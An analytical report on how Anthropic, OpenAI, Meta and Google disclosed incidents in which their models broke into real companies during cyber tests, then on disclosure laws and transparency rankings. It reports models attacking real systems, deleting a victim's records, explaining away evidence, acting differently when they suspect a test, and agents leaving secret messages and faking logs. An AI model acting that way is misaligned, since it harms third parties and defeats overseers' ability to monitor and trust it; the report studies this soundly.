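Anthropic disclosed its incidents after OpenAI, which let it end its post with a list of differences between the two companies' incidents. For example, Anthropic wrote that its models had used an open connection rather than breaking out, and that its newest model had stopped once it identified the target as real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the announcement was partly marketing, and quotes the analyst Chirag Mehta's mock paraphrase of it: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."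 OpenAI's first post on its break-in was also partly promotional, as it invited security teams to apply for access to the company's most capable hacking models.

Part of Anthropic's favourable comparison rested on a claim that the company withdrew on 9 September. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had behaved reasonably given what they had been led to believe. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away signs that their targets were real. It wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. Anthropic also disclosed in September that one model had deleted a victim's records, which was not in the July post.

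Anthropic blames its early mistake partly on its wish to disclose quickly. That is plausible, so a prompt disclosure shouldn't get full credit until the company has checked it. OpenAI's first account was similarly incomplete. Both companies publicly corrected themselves within six weeks.

### Meta and Google confirm press reports

The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* made Meta's incident public. According to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, The Information cited people familiar with the matter and reported that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August.

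Meta said very little about its incident. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*) and compared it to incidents at other companies. Huo (2026) called the statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*. Anthropic, which had used the same supplier, had written that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

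Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. On 20 September, TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) summarised the affair but still described only the misconfiguration in Meta's case. This is weak evidence that Meta had not yet published its retrospective.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) lists Google as the last to disclose among the four companies with incidents in Irregular's tests. The four include OpenAI, whose incident in those tests was separate from the Hugging Face case. Irregular told the affected laboratories in late July, and Google confirmed three break-ins by its model on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google did not think the break-ins required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model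 hacked three other companies* (2026).

Google says that the break-ins caused no damage, that it made sure the three companies knew, and that it worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. Its position has some merit, because everyone who had to act on the information had it. But Google did not name the victims or the model, so outsiders could not tell whether they were using the model responsible.

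Google also said that it did not consider the behaviour misalignment. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn a similar claim about tests that came from the same supplier and had the same fault. Google's claim may be better supported, because Gemini stopped in all three incidents once it identified the companies as real. But one of Anthropic's models had also stopped, and when Anthropic reran that incident from various points, the model usually continued attacking. People outside Google would need Gemini's transcripts or similar experiments to tell whether it stops reliably.

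Less than a month later, Google volunteered much more detail about accidentally penalizing written reasoning, a mistake that had no victims. Google's habits alone can't explain the difference, since the same company made both decisions.

### An incident that a government body reported

In July the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions against a real software project. Anthropic did not control the disclosure of this incident, which the institute made public on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

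The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. It replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

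An outside report makes it harder for a developer to play down an incident, because readers can compare the two accounts. It may not have made much difference here, since Anthropic had already criticized its own models in September, before any outside body had reported on those incidents. The institute also had some interest in blaming the model rather than the test, because it had chosen to leave internet access on.

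METR's access to Anthropic may prove more important. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. Such written permission could inform the public and protect staff from the kind of dispute Korbak described at OpenAI.

### Whether the first disclosure made the others easier

OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's disclosure, since Anthropic says the announcement prompted its search. It probably led indirectly to the other disclosures too. Anthropic writes that neither it nor Irregular knew of the open internet connection until Anthropic's review in July. Irregular then notified the other laboratories within days. If that account is right, Google might never have learned of its own models' break-ins in May without OpenAI's announcement.

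The later disclosures also seem to have done the developers less harm. Meta could describe its incident as similar to what other companies had reported, which made it sound routine. Willison, a programmer who keeps a log of these incidents, introduced Meta's with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". Willison (2026) later joked that Gemini had "finally caught up on Felony Bench" after Google disclosed its own incident.

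Disclosure became less damaging, but this did not lead companies to volunteer it. Meta and Google both waited until a journalist was involved, even though Google had three precedents to follow. Suppose that announcing a break-in does a company 10 units of harm, and that the harm is 15 if a newspaper reveals the break-in first. Staying silent then does less harm on average if the chance of exposure is below two in three. If earlier disclosures reduce the harm of announcing to 6 and change nothing else, the threshold falls to 40%, and more companies should disclose. But once the public is used to such news, exposure does less harm as well. If that harm falls to 9, the threshold returns to two in three, and the company has no more reason to announce than before.

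Google did draw some criticism for waiting to disclose the break-ins. TechSpot accused it in a headline of keeping them quiet "for months", although Google had known about them for only about seven weeks. Before the disclosure, Google had appeared to have nothing to report. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) notes that it had been one of the only laboratories not to have disclosed such a breach.

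Any precedent that may have made disclosure more expected was too weak to bind a large company. These two developers had to disclose because too many people knew. Irregular worked for several competitors, the victims had heard from the developers, and somebody talked about the break-ins. A developer that tests its models entirely in-house has fewer people who might reveal a break-in.

### Developers that look harder find more

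Anthropic would look the worst of the four developers by number of incidents, with four break-ins of its own and another in the British test, but it also published the most about how it had searched. Its first scan covered 141,006 test runs and found six that had led to break-ins. A random check of 5,000 of those runs would have had only about a one-in-five chance of finding any of the six. Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, which is probably why an incident from April went unnoticed until then.

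Even the larger scan missed the fourth incident, which was in a set of transcripts Anthropic had overlooked. Anthropic found it in August because it was gathering material for METR, which it had invited to conduct an outside review that had not yet properly begun. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The table can compare only disclosed incidents. A developer absent from it may have had no break-ins, may not have looked for any, or may have found some and told nobody. Irregular warned only the companies whose models it had tested. The table is good evidence of how these four developers handled break-ins they knew about, but weak evidence of whose models are most likely to break into systems.

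### Customers, contracts and valuation

There is no good evidence on whether any of the four lost customers or contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic mention no such losses in their accounts of the incidents, but a company would be unlikely to report them there, and customers who left quietly wouldn't appear in the news.

All these disclosures came in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue rose sharply at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Any revenue lost because of them was small compared with growth from other causes. Losses could still appear later, because a business on an annual contract that lost confidence in August might not be able to leave until 2027.

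Valuations are even less useful for judging how the market reacted. Anthropic was not yet listed, so it had no share price to show the reaction to its announcements, and it later completed the largest share sale in history. OpenAI later raised money at a lower valuation than it had hoped, but nothing connects that to the Hugging Face incident. Meta and Google were listed at the time, but their share prices mostly reflect advertising. Five days after Google's confirmation, Terzo (2026) wrote in *Google Says Gemini Hacked 3 Companies on Its Own* that investors, regulators and business clients were still trying to work out what it meant.

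The visible drawbacks for companies that disclosed were political and technical. In a letter posted on a U.S. Senate (2026) website, lawmakers rejected misconfiguration as an excuse for Meta's incident and called for federal testing standards and mandatory disclosure. Those rules would apply to the whole industry, including developers that had reported nothing, so the companies that disclosed would bear only part of the burden.

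OpenAI paused one stage of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies would have needed to fix the same problems if the break-ins had stayed secret, so most of this disruption came from the incidents rather than their disclosure. Publicity may have made it harder to cut the repairs short.

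OpenAI also seems to have kept its victim, Hugging Face, as a partner. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, and contributed a friendly quote to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models for security work.

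## What changes when the law requires disclosure

Meta and Google confirmed their models' break-ins only after reporters found out. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, did not require either company to tell the public about them, though it does require both to publish a good deal of other information. New York and the European Union have adopted similar rules. Compulsory publication changes a company's reasons for disclosing and what outsiders can infer from the fact that a company has published something.

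### What a mandate does to the incentives

Disclosure hurts a developer partly by helping its competitors, and that part of the harm shrinks when competitors have to publish too. Suppose two equally strong developers each hold safety information worth 10 to the other, and the staff time and legal risk of publishing set a developer back 3. A developer that publishes alone gives its rival 10 and loses 3 itself. If both publish, each gives away 10 and gets 10 back, so each is down by only 3.

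This works less well between unequal companies. If the leader's information is worth 30 to the challenger and the challenger's is worth 5 to the leader, a mandate makes the leader give away 25 more than it receives. On this reasoning, the leader should resist a disclosure law most. A mandate also doesn't remove the other drawbacks of disclosure, since an alarming test result still brings bad headlines and gives lawyers evidence to use against the company. But reporters may be less inclined to single out one company when all of them have to publish such results.

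When the law requires disclosure, a company that was already publishing stands out less. While system cards are voluntary, a customer can take the existence of one as a sign of care. Once the law requires them, the customer has to read and compare several, which few customers seem to do. The company can still publish more than the legal minimum, but it may gain little by doing so and could reasonably decide to stop at the minimum.

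### Three sets of rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of SB 53 word for word. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can sign it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

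| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Companies that sign; the safety chapter is for the most advanced models |
| What they must publish | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of risk assessments and results | The same, but the framework must go into "detail" | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
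| What only regulators see | Incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Full frameworks and model reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Open for signature since July 2025; the AI Act's duties began on 2 August 2025 |

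California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times as much.

New York is stricter in a few ways. A developer has 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also help fund a new oversight office and file a statement with it naming their owners. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public will at least learn which companies accept that the law applies to them. New York's governor signed the first version of the law in December 2025 and an amended one in March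 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Illinois followed with a similar law in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the state laws could together become a national standard in practice, but that the federal government may challenge or override them. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard".

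### California's revenue threshold

SB 53 has two levels of duty. Anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a few basic facts when releasing it, such as the languages it supports and its intended uses, and must report serious incidents to the state. Only a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. The civil penalties apply only to large developers too, so a smaller company that ignored its duties would break the law but owe no fine under it.

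The law therefore ties disclosure to size. If large developers publish more than small ones from 2026 on, part of the reason will be that the law requires them to, and a correlation between revenue and openness will be weaker evidence of what customers reward. However, the threshold measures a company's wealth more than its position in the AI market, because it counts revenue from the whole group. Google and Meta would exceed it even if their AI models earned nothing.

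The legislature wanted to spare "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the computing threshold already excludes most of them, so the revenue threshold mainly spares small companies that have reached the frontier. A start-up that earned nothing in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would also be spared the heavier duties until January 2028. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. An earlier draft of the law would have let the attorney general rewrite the definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

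There is a reasonable case for some threshold of this kind, since a long safety report takes a larger share of a small company's resources than of a large one's. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report was the basis for SB 53, call thresholds imperfect but necessary and recommend adjusting them over time.

### Who signed the EU code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral signed the whole EU code. According to TechInformed, xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code as "overreach", and no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025).

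Refusing to sign the code of practice did not exempt Meta from the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company might easily sign for these benefits without caring much about openness.

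Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher on the 2025 FMTI, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. The seven scored companies that had signed in full averaged 49 points, and the other six, including xAI, averaged 31. IBM and Writer account for most of this gap. The other five full signatories averaged 36.

Even the smaller gap probably reflects who chose to sign. The code was only five months old when the index came out, so the researchers must have scored mostly practices that predated it. A developer that already published most of what the code calls for had less to change by signing than a secretive one did. There are exceptions, since Mistral signed but scored 18, and AI21 Labs scored 66 without signing. A better test would compare how much each company's score changes by the next edition, using the same questions in both years.

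### Signs of an effect

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its summaries before or when it releases a new frontier model, and some developers have published faster since the law took effect. In 2025, Google and xAI took weeks after public release to publish their first safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In 2026, they took less than a week for Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.5. The Midas Project could accuse xAI of breaking the law even over the shorter delay, so the law has at least given watchdogs a firm deadline to cite.

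Frameworks changed over the same period. xAI finished its framework in August 2025, the month the EU's duties began, and OpenAI has since written a separate document about how it meets the new laws. But campaigners, journalists and index-makers were pressing for the same things, and xAI had promised a framework long before any law required one. The timing therefore suggests, but does not show, that the laws caused these changes.

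SB 53 also addresses two excuses that companies used in 2025 for publishing late or not at all. OpenAI had said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a company can't choose its own definition. But developers rarely publish that figure, so an outsider often can't tell whether the law covers a given model. Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". Under SB 53, a model counts as deployed once third parties can use it, unless the main purpose of giving them access is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still describe a wide public release as an evaluation, but it would have to persuade the attorney general or a court.

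The law may also encourage developers to promise less, because a large developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promises to test for ten dangers and tests for nine breaks the law, while one that promises to test for three and does so complies. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the second month after SB 53 took effect, which is consistent with this concern. But it gave competition as the main reason, and both it and OpenAI had written exceptions into their frameworks before the law existed. SB 53 does stop companies from dropping promises quietly, since a developer must publish and justify any major change within 30 days.

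Incident reporting has been a disappointment so far. California counts an incident as critical if death or injury results from a loss of control or from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights. It also counts any catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it counts a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A state official told a hearing in August that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

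Nobody died, so the official was probably right about most of the definition, but the part about deception is more debatable. METR found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, in a test OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. The state could still have concluded that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would have gone confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public would have had to wait for the office's first annual report, due from January 2027, which will contain only anonymized, aggregated information.

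California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the break-in. Mission Local mentions no fine under SB 53. It quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, as saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### The American government's private tests

The federal government has instead made review voluntary. In August 2026 the White House completed a framework that lets companies submit a model before release, giving the government up to 30 days to review its hacking abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79* reports that officials explained the framework to leading AI companies at a closed meeting and did not plan to publish its details. Democratic senators called for a public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the White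 House's framework.

Private review is much less risky for a developer than public disclosure, since neither competitors nor the press see the results. The developer can give officials details that it would never put in a system card, and the government can act on a danger without revealing it to attackers. But because the results stay private, customers can't use them to choose a safer supplier, and outside researchers can't check whether the tests were any good.

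The review also delays release. A developer that waits 30 days while its rival goes straight to market loses a month of sales, and the company with the better model has the most sales to lose. Voluntary review could therefore fail for much the same reason as voluntary disclosure. But the review may not be very voluntary. The Center for AI Safety points out that the government had already used a supply-chain designation and export controls to restrict access to frontier models, so a developer that declined a review might expect trouble.

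### Objections and replies

Companies worry most about their trade secrets. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let developers remove these from what they publish if they describe the kind of information removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. This protects companies well, perhaps too well, because the developer decides what to cut and readers can't judge whether a cut was justified.

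Publishing details of safeguards could also help attackers get around them. The state laws allow redactions for security too, and regulators receive the most sensitive reports in confidence. Charnock and colleagues argue that letting a few trusted outsiders examine safeguards can strengthen those safeguards. They cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. They also note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about models they use internally, so two companies could satisfy the same rule with very different reports.

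Another objection is that the American constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech. Defenders of disclosure laws can point to *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let states require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information. A test result looks more like such a fact than a definition of hate speech does, but a company's judgement that a catastrophe is unlikely is closer to an opinion, and SB 53 requires both. The law reduces this problem by letting developers write their own frameworks, but that also leads to the most serious complaint about the law.

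A developer can publish everything SB 53 requires and still tell the public very little. The law sets no safety standards of its own and requires no outside audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits.

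In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access voluntarily, so it could set the terms. They examined only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed a problem in May, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. An auditor with legal powers could have insisted on examining a longer period and assessing the response.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends the law as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules that might turn out to be wrong. It concludes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects safety staff who report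 serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company. It does not protect employees for talking to outside evaluators, which is what Korbak says OpenAI objected to in his case.

### Who supported the laws

McKay reports in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. At the time, OpenAI still had more revenue than Anthropic, and Meta, though a far larger company than either, was a challenger in the market for AI models. Market position therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI and Meta both opposed the bill.

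Their positions match their openness somewhat better. Meta scored lowest of the three on the 2025 FMTI and refused to sign the EU code. Anthropic scored highest and already published a safety framework and system cards, so the law would require little change from it and more from its competitors. A mandate would make Anthropic stand out less, but only slightly, because SB 53 requires less than Anthropic was already publishing. Its support may also have been sincere, since a company that believes its technology is dangerous would want its rivals to follow rules even without a commercial benefit.

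OpenAI changed its position after the Hugging Face break-in. In August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). By then Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue, and OpenAI had already received most of the bad publicity from its own incident. A stricter law would burden it less than before and would apply equally to developers that had disclosed nothing. The state's attorney general was also investigating the company, which gave it another reason to sound cooperative.

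## Whether leadership and transparency correlate across developers

Anthropic has the highest safety grade and sells the most to businesses, but IBM, with almost none of the frontier market, has the highest transparency score. Looking for a general pattern requires comparing all the developers, but there are so few of them that the results are unreliable.

The table below sets the two indices beside three measures of market position. Menlo Ventures estimated business use in mid-2025 by asking technical leaders how much of their AI work ran on each company's models, so those figures measure shares of work, not spending. The API figures come from Menlo's September 2026 survey. For consumer use, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026) gives the research firm Emarketer's forecast of the share of American internet users who would use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in 2026. A dash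 means the source has no separate figure for that company.

| | FMTI total, December 2025 (of 100) | AI Safety Index score, July 2026 (of 4.3) | Information-sharing grade, July 2026 | Business use, mid-2025 | US business spending on APIs, September 2026 | US internet users, 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Writer | 72 | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | – | – | – | – | – |
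| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | B+ | 32% | 55% | 5.4% |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | B- | 20% | 9% | 27.4% |
| Amazon | 39 | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | B- | 25% | 31% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | D- | 1% | – | – |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | D+ | 9% | – | – |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | D | – | – | – |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | D- | – | – | – |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | D | – | – | – |
| Midjourney | 14 | – | – | – | – | – |
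| Z.ai | – | 0.88 | D | – | – | – |

None of the market measures covers more than five of these 14 companies, which limits every calculation that follows.

### A study of written commitments

A third ranking covers only what companies have promised in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%, ahead of Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and Nvidia (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

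These scores are low because the study applies the standards of much older industries to a young one. Even so, a company that adopted all the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, three times the median.

Google scored well above Meta on the AI Safety Index but came just behind it in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. They explain that Meta describes threat scenarios and monitoring more explicitly, while Google relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

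A high score shows that a company has written detailed promises, not that it keeps them. Companies also sometimes drop their promises. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

The study also has a disclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped G42 write its framework. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still contained the commitment to pause, so Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI may be out of date.

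### Working out the correlation

The usual formula for a rank correlation is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of companies and D is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks.

In mid-2025 Menlo ranked Anthropic first for business use, followed by OpenAI, Google and Meta. On the FMTI, Anthropic also came first of these four and Meta last, but Google beat OpenAI. Two companies therefore differ by one place each, which makes D equal to 2:

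1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8.

With only four companies, a strong correlation of 0.8 or more would appear one time in six even if business use and transparency were unrelated. The companies can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of these give a correlation that high: the one that matches Menlo's order exactly and the three that differ from it by a single swap of neighbours.

For consumers, the same method gives a correlation of −1. Emarketer ranks ChatGPT ahead of Gemini and Gemini ahead of Claude, which is the reverse of the FMTI order. With three companies, chance also produces an exact reversal one time in six, so the two opposing results are equally weak.

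| Market measure | Transparency measure | Companies | Rank correlation | Chance of a result at least this strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business use, mid-2025 | FMTI total, December 2025 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 in 24 |
| Business use, mid-2025 | FMTI total, December 2025 | 5 (with DeepSeek) | 0.8 | 8 in 120 |
| Business use, mid-2025 | Framework study, December 2025 | 4 | 0.8 | 4 in 24 |
| Business use, mid-2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 5 (with DeepSeek) | 1 | 1 in 120 |
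| US internet users, 2026 | FMTI total, December 2025 | 3 | −1 | 1 in 6 |
| US internet users, 2026 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 3 | −0.5 | 3 in 6 |
| US internet users, 2026 | FMTI safety indicators, December 2025 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 in 6 |

The perfect match with the AI Safety Index is the strongest result in the table, but it is fragile. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave Meta 1.10 and DeepSeek 1.02, and a slightly different panel could easily have reversed their order. The rows also can't be counted as independent evidence, because the first four all use the same market ranking and nearly the same companies.

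That market ranking comes from Menlo, an investor in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, forecast that OpenAI would be far ahead in 2026, with Anthropic and Google tied. For those three companies, the sign of the correlation with the FMTI depends on which investor's survey is used. It is 0.5 with Menlo's figures and about −0.87 with Andreessen Horowitz's.

The consumer result also depends on which FMTI indicators are used. On the safety indicators alone, OpenAI scores highest of the three, just ahead of Anthropic, and Google scores lowest. Using these safety scores instead of the total scores changes the correlation with consumer use from −1 to 0.5.

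The business and consumer rankings probably differ so much because the companies went after different customers. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to MediaPost, and Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott says that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". The choice of customers probably also explains the negative correlation, since consumers are unlikely to avoid Claude because Anthropic publishes too much.

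### A wider sample

Checking where the market leaders rank in a longer list allows the comparison to include companies without market figures. On the July 2026 AI Safety Index, the three largest sellers of frontier models (taking Google as third) hold the top three of nine places. If grades and sales were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 84, because there are 84 ways to choose three places out of nine. The same three companies also led the December 2025 edition, where the chance was 1 in 56. But the second result adds little to the first, because most of the reviewers and much of the evidence were the same.

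IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places on the FMTI. Anthropic came fourth, Google fifth and OpenAI seventh out of 13 companies. About a quarter of the time, three companies picked at random from the 13 would have an average rank at least as good as that of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Most of the apparent disagreement between the two indices comes from which companies they cover. Among the eight companies that appear in both, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold the top three places in each index, and the two orderings have a rank correlation of 0.79. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs are missing from the AI Safety Index because the Future of Life Institute mainly selects companies with the most capable models. To choose companies, it uses Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models' answers. It also considers evidence of continued investment and tries to include each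 of the main regions.

The questions matter as well, since only IBM stays clearly ahead of the frontier developers on the FMTI's safety indicators.

Which list is better depends on the question. The smaller companies are poor comparisons for predicting how a frontier developer behaves as it gains or loses customers, but they show that a company can be very open without leading the market.

### Large companies in the middle

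Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the five companies on the FMTI that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues found that they cluster in the middle of the index. By final totals, they rank fourth to seventh and ninth, with DeepSeek eighth. Their scores range from 31 to 46, while those of the other eight companies range from 14 to 95.

If the 13 companies were ranked at random, a given five would fall within six neighbouring places only about 3% of the time. That figure makes the pattern look somewhat more surprising than it is, because the researchers noticed it after scoring and also compared the companies in several other ways.

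Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. They looked at whether the forum coordinates its members' disclosures and know of no evidence that it does.

A middling total can also result from two opposite tendencies. Compared with the other companies, forum members disclosed much less about what goes into their models and slightly more about how they release and supervise them. Wan and colleagues attribute this to smaller companies being more willing to explain how they build models, and large ones having the staff to write usage rules and privacy policies. On this explanation, the big companies' middling totals are a by-product of publishing what is easy and fairly harmless to disclose and withholding what rivals could use.

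The companies also look less similar on individual indicators. OpenAI and Anthropic got the same mark on 85 of 100 indicators, close to the maximum of 89 possible given their different total scores. Meta matched each of the other four companies on fewer than 70. If one shared incentive explained all five companies' scores, Meta's marks should match the others' more often than they do.

### What changed over time

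The FMTI average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before, but it probably draws on the same index and so isn't independent evidence of the decline.

Much of the 17-point fall came from a change in which companies the index covered. The four companies it added in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5. The nine it scored in both years fell by an average of 5 or 6 points, to 49. Roughly 8 or 9 points of the fall came from the added companies, 5 or 6 from the returning ones, and 3 from the departure of others.

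IBM and Writer, which gained 31 and 16 points, raise even the average for the returning companies. The other seven lost an average of about 14 points.

The questions changed too. Wan and colleagues count 55 new indicators among the 100 used in 2025, and only nine that were unchanged. But some companies clearly did become more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power and described how it caught and punished misuse. In 2025 it named no supplier and said far less about enforcement. Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4.

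The transparency ranking largely reversed between 2023 and 2025. For the six companies in every edition, the rank correlation between the two years is −0.66. In late 2023, OpenAI was near the top in both transparency and business share. Since then, it has lost half its share and its transparency score has fallen 13 points, while Anthropic has gained customers and its score has risen 10 points. These changes are consistent with a positive link between business share and transparency, but Google also gained customers and its score rose by just one point.

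In the AI Safety Index, six of the eight companies graded in both December 2025 and July 2026 got a lower grade for information sharing in the later edition. Anthropic slipped from A- to B+ and OpenAI from B to B-. Google rose from C to B- and Meta from D- to D+. Two of the eight reviewers left between editions and one joined, so a change of a third of a grade may mean nothing. Google's rise was larger, and it came while its share of the business market was falling steeply, according to Menlo.

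### The charge over pause commitments

The AI Safety Index panel makes its most serious accusation against the companies it grades highest. It says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also cites OpenAI's clause on rival releases and says Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

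The reviewers worry most that these rules now depend on competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have not promised to pause first. The Future of Life Institute notes that all three have said they would support a pause, but only if developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

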